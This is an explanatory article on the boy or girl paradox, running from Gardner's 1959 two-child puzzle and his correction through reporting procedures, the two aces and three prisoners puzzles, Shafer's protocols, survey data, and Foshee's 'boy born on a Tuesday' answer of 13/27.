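# The boy or girl paradox and the boy born on a Tuesday: why the answer depends on how the information was obtained

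## Gardner's two-child puzzle and his correction

The boy or girl paradox is a group of short probability puzzles about families with two children. The solver learns something about the children's sexes, most often that at least one is a boy, and must find the probability that both are boys. Able people have defended two answers, 1/3 and 1/2, since 1959. The calculation requires only counting, but the puzzles confuse people because the usual wording doesn't say how the solver got the information, and the answer depends on that. A version that the puzzle designer Gary Foshee presented in 2010 adds that the boy was born on a Tuesday, which introduces a third possible answer, 13/27.

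Martin Gardner made the puzzle famous through his monthly column on recreational mathematics in the magazine *Scientific American*. He included it in a set of brain-teasers in May 1959 and reprinted it in *Nine More Problems*, a chapter of a book that collected the columns. The puzzle consists of two questions. Mr. Smith has two children, and at least one of them is a boy; what is the probability that both are boys? Mr. Jones has two children, and the older is a girl; what is the probability that both are girls? Gardner answered 1/3 for Smith and 1/2 for Jones. Börgers and Nour Eddine (2023) remark in *Variations on the two-child problem* that people who pose the Smith question generally hope to hear 1/2 so that they can triumphantly correct it.

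### Counting 400 families

Both answers assume that a child is equally likely to be a boy or a girl, that the sex of the first child does not affect the sex of the second, and that there are no twins. In *Martin Gardner's Mistake* (2011), the mathematician Tanya Khovanova acknowledges that equal numbers of boys and girls are only an approximation and that twins exist. Roughly 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, and identical twins share a sex, so their sexes are not independent. These facts change the answers only slightly. With 105 boys to 100 girls, Gardner's 1/3 becomes about 0.344, and nobody has disputed 1/3 because of that difference.

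Among 400 two-child families in exactly the proportions that the assumptions predict, 100 have two boys, 100 have an older boy and a younger girl, 100 have an older girl and a younger boy, and 100 have two girls. Mixed families, meaning those with one boy and one girl in either birth order, therefore number 200, twice as many as families with two boys. This is why "two boys", "one of each" and "two girls" are not equally likely.

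Before anyone says anything about Mr. Smith, the probability that he has two boys is 100/400, or 1/4. The question asks for something else, a conditional probability: the probability of one thing given that another is true, written P(A | B). To find it by counting, discard every family for which B is false and see what share of the remainder has A. In symbols,

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

For Mr. Jones, B is "the older child is a girl". This holds in 200 families, and 100 of those have two girls, so the answer is 100/200 = 1/2. For Mr. Smith, B is "at least one child is a boy". This excludes only the 100 families with two girls. Of the remaining 300, 100 have two boys, so the answer is 100/300 = 1/3. Börgers and Nour Eddine simulated ten million families and found that a fraction 0.33326 of those with at least one boy had two boys. The simulation confirms the arithmetic but does not resolve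 the puzzle, because the program starts by selecting all the families with at least one boy, and we are not told whether Mr. Smith was chosen this way.

The answers for Smith and Jones differ because "older" identifies a particular child, whose sex carries no information about the sibling, while "at least one" doesn't identify either child. *Math Puzzle*, a Scientific American web page that reprints a version of the item, illustrates the difference with coins. Suppose someone hides a tossed coin under a hand, and you toss your own coin, which lands heads. The hidden coin is still equally likely to be heads or tails, because you know which coin is heads, just as you know which of Mr. Jones's children was described. It would be a mistake to argue that at least one of the two coins is heads, so the hidden coin is tails with probability 2/3. If that argument worked, anybody could beat the odds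 on a hidden coin by tossing another one next to it.

### The correction of October 1959

Readers wrote in to protest, and five months after the puzzle appeared, Gardner (1959), in *Mathematical Games*, conceded the point in a column on probability and ambiguity. He wrote that the answer to the Smith question depends on how somebody obtained the information that at least one child is a boy. This reporting procedure determines which families are considered and which true fact about a family we are told. Gardner described two procedures that both produce the same sentence about Mr. Smith.

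One is a filter procedure. It fixes a trait in advance, here "has at least one boy", discards every family without it, and draws a family at random from the rest. Of the 400 families, 300 remain, and 100 of those have two boys, so the original answer of 1/3 is correct. Börgers and Nour Eddine give an everyday example, which assumes that all the children are of school age. A school principal asks the families who have boys to go to another room to hear about athletics, and Mr. Smith gets up. Every father of a boy gets up, whether or not he also has a daughter, so an observer who knows that Smith has two children should put the chance of two boys at 1/3.

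Gardner's alternative draws one family at random from all two-child families. An informant who knows both children must then make a statement. If both are boys, he says that at least one is a boy, and if both are girls, he says that at least one is a girl. If the family has one of each, he picks one child at random and names that child's sex. This amounts to a random-child procedure, which picks one of a family's two children at random and reports that child's traits. The two are equivalent because the choice of child doesn't affect the report when both children are the same sex.

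If the informant reports on each of the 400 families, he says "boy" for all 100 families with two boys, half of the 200 mixed families, and none of the 100 families with two girls. He therefore says "boy" for 200 families, of which 100 have two boys, so the probability that both children are boys is 1/2.

| Kind of family | Number | Kept by the filter | Informant says "boy" | Informant says "girl" |
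|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two boys | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Mixed | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Two girls | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 400 | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Share with two boys | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

The informant and the filter differ only in the row for mixed families. "At least one is a boy" is true of all 200, but the informant says it of only 100. He makes a different true statement about the other 100, so a solver who hears him say "boy" can rule those families out. The filter keeps every mixed family, so it gives the solver no reason to rule any out.

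Gardner had a quicker way to see the 1/2. The informant makes a statement in each of the four equally likely cases, and in two of them the children are of the same sex. This also gives an argument against answering 1/3 under the random-child procedure. Anyone who says the children match with probability 1/3 on hearing "boy" must, by the same reasoning, say 1/3 on hearing "girl". Since the informant always says one or the other, the probability would have to be 1/3 even before he speaks, but at that point it is 200 out of 400, or 1/2.

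The answer for Mr. Jones, 1/2, is largely unaffected by these changes in assumptions, and Khovanova observes that it was never controversial. A filter for "the older child is a girl" keeps 200 families, half of them with two girls. Suppose instead that the informant picks a child at random and reports both its sex and its place in the birth order. He will say that the older child is a girl for 50 of the families with two girls and for 50 of those with an older girl and a younger boy, so the answer is still 1/2. An odder informant could change it. If he mentioned a daughter whenever there was one, and picked at random only between two daughters, he would say that the older child is a girl for 50 of the families with two girls and for all 100 of those with an older girl and a younger boy, and the answer would fall to 1/3.

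Gardner concluded in his correction that the question as printed has no answer until someone specifies how the information was obtained. He did not replace 1/3 with 1/2. Khovanova calls the original solution a mistake, and it was one, because 1/3 is the right answer to a slightly different question from the one Gardner asked in the May column.

Gardner presented the correction alongside other problems with the same defect. If one picks two points on a stick at random and then breaks it at both, the probability that the three pieces will form a triangle is 1/4. For breaking the stick once and then breaking one of the two pieces, chosen at random, Gardner gave 1/6. (The 1/6 was a mistake copied from an older textbook. In his own book he called it "entirely wrong" and put the value at about 0.193.) The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle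 inscribed in it is 1/3 if one picks two points on the circumference, 1/2 if one picks a point along a diameter for the chord to cross at right angles, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint anywhere in the circle.

The column's last puzzle states the reporting procedure explicitly, and people still get it wrong. Three prisoners, A, B and C, are sentenced to death, and the governor pardons one of them at random. Prisoner A asks the warden to name one of the other two who will die, and to toss a coin between B and C if A is the one pardoned. The warden names B. Prisoner A reasons that only he and C are left, so his chance of a pardon has risen from 1/3 to 1/2.

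A's chance of a pardon is still 1/3 after the warden names B, but C's has risen to 2/3. Across 600 such lotteries, each prisoner is pardoned 200 times on average. When C is pardoned, the warden must name B, and when B is pardoned, he must name C. When A is pardoned, the coin makes the warden name B in 100 lotteries and C in the other 100. He therefore names B in 300 lotteries, and A is pardoned in 100 of those. The coin halves the weight of the case in which the warden had a choice, just as the random pick does in a mixed family. If the warden had instead named B whenever he was free to, he would have named B in 400 lotteries, A would have been pardoned in 200 of them, and A's estimate of 1/2 would have been correct.

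### How the correction fared

Gardner remarked that the best mathematicians could overlook such ambiguities. As evidence, he said that the two-child problem appeared "in unanswerable form" in one of the best recent college textbooks on modern mathematics, but he did not name the book. Sixty years later, according to Börgers and Nour Eddine, the puzzle is in most introductory probability textbooks. They themselves start by giving 1/3 as the answer and only later discuss the tacit assumption behind it. They also credit the puzzle to the October column, although that is where Gardner withdrew the answer.

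Gardner's own book may have helped spread the error. He left the old solution in full and added a note after it in square brackets, where he wrote that readers' protests and further thought had persuaded him that the problem was ambiguous and needed more data. The explanation comes five chapters later. The Cambridge edition, *Origami, Eleusis, and the Soma Cube* (Gardner, 2008), keeps this arrangement. Khovanova found the uncorrected solution much better known than the correction, and met people who cited Gardner as the final authority for the uncorrected one.

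Scientific American's website has both the October column, with the two procedures intact, and a separate page for the puzzle. As of June 2026, the puzzle page still gave the 1/3 solution with no correction or mention of one. Its question is also worded worse than the original, because it is about the probability that "the other child" is a boy. That phrase makes sense only if someone has already picked out one child, which happens in the random-child procedure but not in the filter.

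In the page's last coin example, a second person tosses two coins and reports that there is a head among them, having chosen which coin to report by "picking this coin at random". According to Scientific American, you can bet on tails for the other coin and expect to win two times out of three. Taken literally, this is Gardner's informant with coins in place of children. In 400 double tosses he would say "heads" 200 times, and the other coin would be tails in 100 of those, so the bettor would win only half the time. On a more charitable reading, the informant looks for heads first and chooses at random only when both coins are heads. He then reports a head in 300 of the 400 double tosses, and the other coin is tails in 200 of them, so two out of three is right.

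## How the reporting procedure fixes the answer

Gardner's two procedures differ only in how often a mixed family gives rise to the sentence "at least one is a boy". A short formula extends the comparison to any procedure. Let *a* be the chance that we hear the sentence if the family has two boys, and *m* the chance that we hear it if the family is mixed. An honest informant never says it of two girls. To apply Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, we weight each kind of family by how common it is and by how likely it was to produce what we heard:

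P(two boys | we hear "at least one is a boy") = (1/4)*a* / ((1/4)*a* + (1/2)*m*) = *a* / (*a* + 2*m*).

Out of 400 families, we hear the sentence from 100*a* families with two boys and 200*m* mixed ones. The formula has a 2 because mixed families are twice as common as families with two boys.

The filter procedure has *a* = *m* = 1, which gives 1/3. The random-child procedure has *a* = 1 and *m* = 1/2, which gives 1/2. Only the ratio of *a* to *m* matters, so if Mr. Smith mentions having a boy one time in ten, whether he has one son or two, then *a* = *m* = 1/10 and the answer is still 1/3.

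Using *a* and *m* assumes the message reading of the puzzle, which treats the sentence as a report that might have been different. The event reading treats the sentence only as a condition on families, without modeling a speaker, and gives 1/3.

Khovanova describes two fathers whose habits of speech lead to the two extreme answers. One brags about his sons and always mentions as many as he can. With two boys he says "I have two boys", so he says "at least one is a boy" only when he has a single son. For him *a* = 0 and *m* = 1, and the probability of two boys is 0. The other father plays his sons down. If he has a boy and a girl, he talks about the girl, so he says "at least one is a boy" only when he has two boys. For him *a* = 1 and *m* = 0, and the probability is 1.

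She leaves the reader to invent procedures for the answers in between, which the formula makes easy. The answer is *p* when *m*/*a* = (1 − *p*)/(2*p*). For 3/4 the ratio is 1/6, so a father of two boys could always say the sentence and a father of one boy could say it one time in six. The sentence can also give no information about whether there are two boys. With *a* = 2/3 and *m* = 1, the answer is 1/4, the same as before he spoke.

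### Mr. Smith goes for a walk

We can also learn that a man has a son by meeting the boy. In *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities*, the psychologists Maya Bar-Hillel and Ruma Falk (1982) imagine meeting Mr. Smith, a father of two, in the street with a young boy whom he introduces as his son. If fathers choose at random which child to take with them, a father of two boys will always be with a boy, and a father of a boy and a girl will be with the boy half the time. Then *a* = 1 and *m* = 1/2, so the probability that the child at home is also a boy is 1/2. Bar-Hillel and Falk then suppose a culture in which fathers always prefer to walk with a boy. In that case *a* = *m* = 1, and the probability is 1/3.

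If the father chose at random which child to take out, half the fathers of mixed families would have been out with a daughter. Seeing him with a son therefore rules out those families as well as the families with two girls, so the probability that both children are boys is 1/2. It would be 1/3 if seeing the son ruled out only the families with two girls.

Falk's *Conditional Probabilities* (1986) describes the mistake in general terms. People condition on something they have inferred from the evidence, such as "not two girls", when they should condition on the evidence itself, "a child picked at random is a boy". In her real-life example, a woman is expecting twins, and two boys, two girls and one of each are equally likely beforehand. (For twins the mixed case isn't twice as common, because identical twins share a sex.) A laboratory tests cells from one of the two amniotic sacs, picked at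 random, and finds a boy. Two boys would always give that result and a mixed pair would give it half the time, so the probability of two boys is 1/(1 + 1/2), or 2/3. Someone who only ruled out two girls would get 1/2.

In 1986, a critic named Nathan objected that Bar-Hillel and Falk had applied mathematics to problems too loosely worded for it. Nathan wanted solvers to first make sure that a problem had a unique formal solution. Bar-Hillel replied in *Discussion: How To Solve Probability Teasers* (1989) that real-life problems seldom meet this requirement. The twins example supports her reply, because the expectant mother can ask the laboratory how it picked the sac even though her problem isn't formally stated.

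The reporting procedure can matter even when we know that the older child is a girl, as in the problem of Mr. Jones. In *Mr. Jones*, Khovanova imagines running into him at a shopping mall, where he says he is buying a gift for his older daughter. She would guess that he has two daughters, because a man with one daughter and one son would normally say "my daughter". Families with two girls and families with an older girl and a younger boy are equally common, so the probability of two girls depends only on how much more likely a father of two girls is to say "my older daughter". If he is ten times as likely to say it, the probability is 10/11.

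Khovanova also lists procedures that she says give an answer of 1/2 for Mr. Jones, but one of them gives 1/3. In that procedure, the father talks about a daughter whenever he has one, and chooses between daughters at random only if he has two.

### The two aces

The same issue arises with cards, where the result can't be attributed to how fathers behave. In *Drawing Two Aces*, a puzzle posted on the web forum LessWrong, a player draws two cards from a pack of only four. Two of the four are aces, one in spades and one in hearts, and we can take the rest to be the twos of clubs and diamonds. There are six equally likely hands, one of which is the pair of aces.

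Suppose we ask "Do you have the ace of spades?" and the player says yes. Three hands contain that card, so the chance of two aces is 1/3. If we ask "Do you have an ace?" and the player says yes, only the hand with both twos is ruled out. Five hands remain, so the chance is 1/5. Naming the suit changes the chance, which many people find odd. A player whose only ace is the ace of hearts would say no to the first question but yes to the second, so a yes to the first question rules out two more hands.

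Now suppose we ask whether the player has an ace, hear yes, and then ask the player to name one, choosing at random if there are two. The player names the ace of spades. The probability that the player has both aces is still 1/5, rather than the 1/3 we got by asking about the ace of spades directly, even though in both cases we know the player holds that card. The table shows 600 deals, 100 for each possible hand.

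| Hand | Deals | Yes to "the ace of spades?" | Yes to "an ace?" | Says yes to "an ace?", then names spades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both aces | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Ace of spades and a two | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Ace of hearts and a two | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Both twos | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 600 | 300 | 500 | 250 |
| Share with both aces | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

A player with both aces names spades only half the time, which cancels the effect of ruling out hands with only the ace of hearts. A reader of the post simulated 10,000 draws and got 0.205.

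The symmetry argument that rules out 1/3 under the random-child procedure also works here. The player must name one suit or the other, so if naming either suit raised the chance of two aces to 1/3, the chance would already have been 1/3 before the player named one, but it was 1/5. The reasoning for 1/3 goes wrong because it treats "has the ace of spades" and "has the ace of hearts" as mutually exclusive, like "names spades" and "names hearts", when the hand with both aces belongs to both cases.

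The answer depends on the random choice. A player who names spades whenever possible does so in 300 deals, of which 100 have both aces, so the answer is 1/3. A player who prefers hearts names spades only when it is the only ace, so the answer is 0.

### Shafer's protocols

The statistician Glenn Shafer used the two aces puzzle in 1985 to argue that people should think differently about conditional probability. Neufeld and Finnestad (2021), in *One game show, two boys, two aces, three prisoners*, recount his awkward version. The dealer asks a colleague whether he has an ace. The colleague says yes, then adds with a smile that he has the ace of hearts.

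The player named the suit without being asked, and we don't know what he would have said with a different hand. Let *a* now be the chance that a player with both aces makes this remark, and *m* the chance that a player with only the ace of hearts makes it. The rules of the game don't determine either value. One possible hand has both aces and two have only the ace of hearts, so the probability of two aces is again *a*/(*a* + 2*m*). If he would have named an ace whenever he had one, choosing at random between two, the probability is 1/5. If he makes the remark only when he has both aces, it is 1.

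Shafer concluded that we may condition on a piece of news only if a protocol had already included it among the things we might learn. A protocol, in his sense, sets out in advance what we may learn at each step. In *Comment*, Shafer (2021) pictures it as a branching tree with far fewer branching points than there are events one could write down.

Suppose we learn the sex of the older child in a two-child family and then the sex of the younger. The four kinds of family can be grouped into 16 events, but this protocol has only seven possible states of knowledge: one at the start, two after we learn the older child's sex, and four at the end. We never know only that at least one child is a boy, because by the time we can rule out two girls, we also know which child is a boy. P(two boys | at least one boy) is well defined and equals 1/3, but it is never the right probability for us to assign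 to two boys under this protocol. For it to be right, the protocol must include a step at which we learn only that at least one child is a boy, such as a truthful yes to the question "Is at least one of them a boy?"

Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them by conditioning. Their standard reply, which Shafer reports, is that one should condition on everything one has learned, including the fact that one learned it. If we aren't sure how the news reached us, we can assign probabilities to the different ways it might have. Someone who thinks it equally likely that Mr. Smith was answering a direct question about boys and that he was describing a child picked at random would set *a* = 1 and *m* = 3/4, and get 2/5.

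Shafer answers that this concedes his point, because a model of everything we might have learned is a protocol. He considers it deceptive not to say that we need one, and thinks that once we say so, we will often find that we can't supply one. For example, the arithmetic behind the 2/5 is sound, but nothing in the puzzle supports even odds between those two stories or limits us to two. Shafer concludes that updating by formula is one limited tool among several, and that we need other ways of weighing evidence we did not anticipate.

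### A survey of families and an experiment on students

In the 1990s Marilyn vos Savant, a columnist for the American magazine *Parade*, compared a woman with two children, at least one of them a boy, with a man with two children, the older a boy. Counting as Gardner did in his original solution, she put the chance of two boys at 1 in 3 for the woman and 1 in 2 for the man. Some readers doubted the 1 in 3, so she asked women with exactly two children, at least one of them a boy, to write in. Stansfield and Carlton (2009), in *The Most Widely Publicized Gender Problem in Human Genetics*, report that 17,946 did, and that 35.9% of them had two boys.

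This is good evidence against the belief that half of all such families have two boys. It is not evidence about which reading the puzzle calls for, because vos Savant invited replies only from mothers with at least one boy. That makes *a* = *m*, except for any differences in who chose to write. To imitate the random-child procedure, she would have had to ask all mothers of two to pick a child by tossing a coin and report its sex. About half of those reporting a boy would have had two boys. Both surveys would have been accurate, but a solver would still have to decide which one resembled the way the information about the woman was obtained.

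The slight excess of boys at birth raises the expected share to 34.4%, below the 35.9% she got. The replies came from volunteers, and if mothers of two boys were 7% more likely to write in than mothers of one boy, that alone would account for the gap. In a federal health survey covering 1987 to 1993, whose interviewers chose the families, 34.0% of the two-child families with at least one boy had two boys (11,334 of 33,365).

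Stansfield and Carlton are mainly concerned that real births depart slightly from the textbook assumptions. More boys than girls are born, the chance of a boy appears to vary between couples, and parents decide whether to have another child partly based on the sexes of the children they have. In federal data for 1998 to 2002, 33.4% of two-child families with at least one boy had two boys. Among three-child families with at least one boy in the first two births, the first two were both boys in 39.4%, which is consistent with parents of two boys being more inclined to try again. More recently, WBHM's *Have all girls or all boys?* reported on a Harvard analysis of about 146,000 pregnancies, which also found that children of the same sex cluster in families. These effects change the filter's answer by a few percentage points at most, far less than the difference between 1/3 and 1/2.

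In *Partition–Edit–Count* (2004), Fox and Levav found much larger shifts in an experiment on how people read the puzzle. They gave the puzzle to 122 business students who had recently studied conditional probability. In one version, Mr. Smith says that he has two children and "at least one of them is a boy", and the question is how likely it is that the other child is a boy. In the other, he says "it is not the case that they are both girls", and the question is how likely it is that both are boys.

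| Answer | "At least one", "the other child" (60 students) | "Not both girls", "both children" (62 students) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 85% | 39% |
| 1/3 | 3.3% | 31% |
| 1/4 | 3.3% | 24% |

Fox and Levav explain the shift by a three-step habit in which people divide the situation into possibilities they treat as equally likely, strike out those the new information excludes, and count what is left. The wording "the other child" suggests two possibilities, boy or girl, which gives an answer of 1/2. "Both children" suggests the four kinds of family, and striking out the one with two girls gives 1/3. A student who lists all four and forgets to strike one out gets 1/4, an answer that was much more common under the "both children" wording.

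The students' written explanations fit this account fairly well and help explain why 39% still answered 1/2. Of the students who listed possibilities under the second wording, 37% listed three: two boys, one of each, and two girls. Ruling out two girls leaves two possibilities, and these students forgot that one of each is twice as common as two boys.

Fox and Levav take 1/3 to be the correct answer to both versions. They chose the puzzle partly because it seemed free of a complication in the Monty Hall problem, where a host who knows where the prize is decides which door to open. But in their wording, Mr. Smith likewise knows the sex of both children and decides what to disclose. A father who says that his children are not both girls sounds as if someone has just asked him whether they are, and such a question makes *a* = *m* and 1/3 correct. A father who volunteers that at least one is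 a boy might equally have mentioned a girl. Some of the shift could therefore be a reasonable response to the different statement. Because the question changed too, the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the statement.

The 85% is still weak support for the random-child procedure. Many students defended 1/2 by observing that the sex of one child doesn't affect the sex of the other. That reasoning works for Mr. Jones, whose older child's sex we know, but it ignores how Mr. Smith came to mention a boy. A student who relied on it would have given the same answer if Mr. Smith had been selected for having at least one boy.

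## The boy born on a Tuesday

Gary Foshee, a puzzle collector and designer from near Seattle, added a weekday to Gardner's puzzle in 2010. He presented it at the Gathering for Gardner, a biennial convention in Atlanta for mathematicians, magicians and puzzle enthusiasts. As Bellos (2010) reported in *Mathemagical*, Foshee said that he had two children, added "One is a boy born on a Tuesday", and asked for the probability that he had two boys. He then said that people first wonder what Tuesday has to do with it, and that it has everything to do with it.

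According to Bellos, Foshee meant to ask about proportions. Without the weekday, the question would be what share of two-child families with at least one boy have two boys. This is Gardner's filter procedure, and the answer is 1/3. Adding the weekday limits the filter to families with at least one son born on a Tuesday, and the answer becomes 13/27, which is much closer to 1/2.

### Counting the 196 combinations

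The count also assumes that a child is equally likely to be born on any day of the week and that the day has nothing to do with the child's sex. (Hospitals schedule fewer births for weekends, but this barely changes the answer.) Each child is then one of 14 equally likely kinds, a boy or a girl born on one of seven days, so there are 14 × 14 = 196 equally likely kinds of two-child family. Of these, 49 have two boys, 98 have a boy and a girl, and 49 have two girls.

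In a mixed family that passes the filter, the son was born on a Tuesday and his sister on any day. That makes seven combinations with the son older and seven with him younger, or 14 in all. Among families with two boys, the older was born on a Tuesday in seven combinations and the younger in seven, but both counts include the combination in which both were born on a Tuesday, so there are only 13 different combinations. The filter therefore keeps 27 combinations, 13 of them with two boys.

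This assumes "one" means "at least one". The statistician Andrew Gelman (2010), in *Hype about conditional probability puzzles*, points out that if Foshee meant exactly one, the combination with two Tuesday boys is excluded and the answer is 12/26.

The same method works for any trait. Let *p* be the share of boys who have it, and suppose that brothers have it independently of each other. A mixed family has a boy with the trait with probability *p*. A family with two boys has none with probability (1 − *p*)², so it has at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − *p*². These are the *m* and *a* of the formula *a*/(*a* + 2*m*), which gives

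P(two boys | at least one boy with the trait) = (2*p* − *p*²) / (4*p* − *p*²) = (2 − *p*) / (4 − *p*).

| Trait | *p* | Probability of two boys |
|---|---|---|
| Born on some day of the week | 1 | 1/3 |
| Born in the first half of the year | 1/2 | 3/7, about 0.429 |
| Born on a Tuesday | 1/7 | 13/27, about 0.481 |
| Born on April 1 | 1/365 | 729/1459, about 0.4997 |

If every boy has the trait, requiring a boy with the trait is the same as requiring a boy, and the answer is 1/3. As the trait becomes rarer and *p* approaches 0, the answer approaches 1/2.

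The answer rises above 1/3 because a family with two boys has two chances to pass the filter, while a mixed family has only one. Börgers and Nour Eddine compare this to holding two raffle tickets. If families with two boys passed at exactly twice the rate of mixed families, this would make up for there being half as many of them, and the answer would be 1/2. Their rate is less than double because a family in which both boys have the trait still passes only once. This overlap is uncommon when the trait is rare, so the answer is close to 1/2, but if every boy has the trait, the second boy adds nothing and the answer stays at 1/3.

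Allen Downey (2026), in *The Girl Born on Tuesday*, exaggerates the effect to make it easier to see. Suppose one family has one girl and another has ten, and he picks one of the two families at random. If it has a girl born on a Tuesday, he probably picked the family with ten, because the chance of having at least one such girl is about 79% for that family and 1/7 (about 14%) for the other. Finding a Tuesday girl is evidence that the family has many girls, even though being born on a Tuesday doesn't cause a girl to have sisters.

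In another variant, one of the two children is a girl named Florida. D'Agostini's *On the so-called Boy or Girl Paradox* (2010) connects this variant with the book *The Drunkard's Walk*. If one girl in 1,000 has that name and parents name each daughter independently, the same formula gives a probability of 0.4999 that both children are girls.

Parents rarely give two daughters the same name, however. *Revisiting the name variant of the two-children problem* (Paindaveine and Spindel, 2023) examines what happens if they never do. The usual treatment also assumes that the name is equally common among younger and older children. The answer is then exactly 1/2, because no family has two Floridas.

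Suppose parents choose names by popularity and skip a name they have already used. The probability that a two-child family with a girl called Florida has two girls can then be anything between 1/3 and 1. For example, if 90% of first daughters are called Mary and the rest are split evenly between Florida and one other name, a girl with an older sister called Mary will be called Florida half the time. Most girls called Florida therefore have an older sister, and the probability of two girls is about 0.83. If there are many names and none is very popular, the probability stays close to 1/2.

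### Khovanova's four procedures

A father could say "I have a son born on a Tuesday" for reasons unrelated to Foshee's filter. Khovanova works out the answer for four procedures. The table shows, for each procedure, in how many of the 196 kinds of family the father would say this, on average.

| Procedure | Mixed families (of 98) | Families with two boys (of 49) | Probability of two boys |
|---|---|---|---|
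| Any father of two tosses a coin to pick a child, then gives its sex and weekday | 7 | 7 | 1/2 |
| A father with at least one son gives a son's weekday | 14 | 7 | 1/3 |
| A father with a son born on a Tuesday says so | 14 | 13 | 13/27 |
| A father with a child born on a Tuesday gives that child's sex | 13 | 13 | 1/2 |

The coin toss is the random-child procedure with a weekday added. In a family with two boys, the chosen boy was born on a Tuesday with probability 1/7, so 7 of the 49 families produce the sentence. In a mixed family, the coin must also pick the son, which halves the probability to 1/14, so 7 of the 98 families produce the sentence. Half of these 14 families have two boys, so the probability of two boys is 1/2.

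Suppose we keep only fathers with at least one son and ask each for the weekday on which a son was born. A father of one boy answers "Tuesday" with probability 1/7, and so does a father of two boys who picks one of them at random. Since both kinds of father are equally likely to say "Tuesday", the probability of two boys remains 1/3, as with Gardner's original filter.

Börgers and Nour Eddine give a similar example with a name. The government orders every family with at least one boy to send one to register for the draft, and Mr. Smith arrives with a boy who introduces himself as Adam. If parents of two boys choose between them by tossing a coin, the probability that the Smiths have two boys is about 1/3, because they had to send a boy whatever his name was. Treating the evidence as only the fact that the Smiths have a son named Adam would give about 1/2 instead.

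The third procedure is the filter that Foshee intended. In Khovanova's unambiguous version of the puzzle, someone picks a father of two at random and asks him whether he has a son born on a Tuesday. If he says yes, the probability that he has two boys is 13/27.

A filter for a Tuesday child of either sex keeps 13 of the 49 families with two boys and 26 of the 98 mixed families, the same proportion of each. If both children were born on a Tuesday, the father picks one at random to report. He therefore reports a son in half of the 26 mixed families and in all 13 families with two boys, so the probability of two boys is 13/26 = 1/2. In these four cases, Tuesday affects the answer only when someone chose it in advance and applied it to sons alone.

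### Why the seven weekdays don't average to 13/27

Filtering for families with a boy born on a Wednesday, or on any other given day, also gives a probability of 13/27 that both children are boys. Filtering for families with at least one boy gives 1/3, even though every such family has a boy born on some day of the week.

We can find the mistake by making seven lists of the kinds of family with a son, one for each weekday on which a son could be born. Each list has 13 kinds with two boys and 14 with a boy and a girl, for a total of 91 and 98 entries across the seven lists. Each kind with a boy and a girl appears only once, because it has only one son. But there are only 49 kinds with two boys. The 42 whose sons were born on different weekdays appear on two lists each, and the 7 whose sons were born on the same weekday appear on one, which makes 84 + 7 = 91 entries.

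Averaging the answers from the seven lists gives 91/189 = 13/27, but this counts those 42 families twice. Counting every family once gives 49/147 = 1/3. We can average over a set of cases only if no two of them can be true together, but a father can have one son born on a Tuesday and another on a Friday. The same mistake came up with the two aces, where a hand can contain both.

In *Some Thoughts on Tuesday's Child*, the writer Greg Egan illustrates the overlap with a dartboard made of six identical teardrops. Their green parts all cover the same circle in the middle, while their blue parts hardly overlap. Each teardrop is nearly 90% green, but the whole board is only about 60% green. If we choose a teardrop beforehand and count only the darts that hit it, each of those darts has a nearly 90% chance of being on green. If we throw at the whole board and someone then tells us the number of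 a teardrop that the dart hit, the chance is still about 60%.

In a variant by Isaac King, we learn about the boy before we learn which day he was born. King tweeted it after the Tuesday puzzle went viral on Twitter, according to the LessWrong post *Practicing Bayesian Epistemology with "Two Boys" Probability Puzzles*. A parent of two has at least one boy, born on a day that the parent will reveal in five minutes. What is the probability of two boys now, and what will it be after we hear the day?

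Suppose the parent was answering a direct question about boys, so the probability of two boys is 1/3. If the parent then names a son's weekday, picking at random if there are two sons, the probability stays at 1/3 whatever the day. If the parent instead says "Tuesday" whenever that is true, hearing "Tuesday" raises the probability to 13/27. Hearing another day lowers it to 3/10, because 36 of the 120 kinds of family with sons but no Tuesday son have two boys. Learning the day can't raise the probability in every case, because the average of 13/27 and 3/10, weighted by the 27 kinds of family that would say "Tuesday" and the 120 that would name another day, is the original 1/3.

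### The dispute over Foshee's sentence

The mathematician Keith Devlin at first thought the weekday was irrelevant and the answer was 1/3. In an April 2010 column, now collected in *2010 Posts*, he gave 13/27 and said how much the size of the difference had surprised him. Of the many readers who wrote in, pure mathematicians and puzzle specialists mostly admired the problem, while applied mathematicians and statisticians mostly objected to it.

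A month later Devlin agreed with the statisticians about the wording. He wrote that he would have been right if he had asked about a man chosen at random, given that the man has two children and at least one is a boy born on a Tuesday. But his version began "I tell you", which leaves open why the speaker said this and what else he might have said. If custom required parents to mention the older child first, the answer would be 1/2. It would also be 1/2 if the speaker happened to be out with one of his children and said, "Meet George, a Tuesday child."

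Devlin still thought there was a case for 13/27. He argued that people who like probability puzzles conventionally read a man talking about his children as a livelier way of describing a family drawn from a population. One of his readers suggested a scenario in which 13/27 would be literally correct. A judge asks a witness with two children whether at least one is a boy born on a Tuesday. Devlin added that the judge would have to insist on a yes or no.

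In *Conditional Probability and "He Said, She Said"*, Winkler describes a similar scene for the version without a weekday. He calls it unlikely but thinks anyone who answers 1/3 has to assume it. He overstates this, since 1/3 requires only that *a* = *m*. Yuval Peres, a probabilist then at Microsoft Research, argues in Science News' *When intuition and math probably look wrong* that 1/2 is usually the most reasonable answer in real life. For 13/27 to be right, a parent would have to pick out a son because he was a boy born on a Tuesday, and say nothing if neither child qualified.

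Gelman first solved the puzzle by counting cases. In a postscript, he agreed with readers who said that the evidence is Foshee's statement that one of his children is a boy born on a Tuesday, not the fact itself. A solver therefore needs a model of what Foshee might have said. Gelman dislikes puzzles of this kind because the standard solutions hide their assumptions.

Khovanova argues that the question is under-defined, because the answer depends on why the father mentions only a son and only Tuesday. To defend this, she invents an opponent, Jack, who says that the answer is 13/27 and would be the same for Wednesday. Jack gives the same answer if the father mumbles the day or breaks off before naming one, since the day makes no difference. He has no reply when the father says that he has a son but can't remember when he was born. By Jack's reasoning, the answer would still be 13/27, although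 the father has told us only that he has a son.

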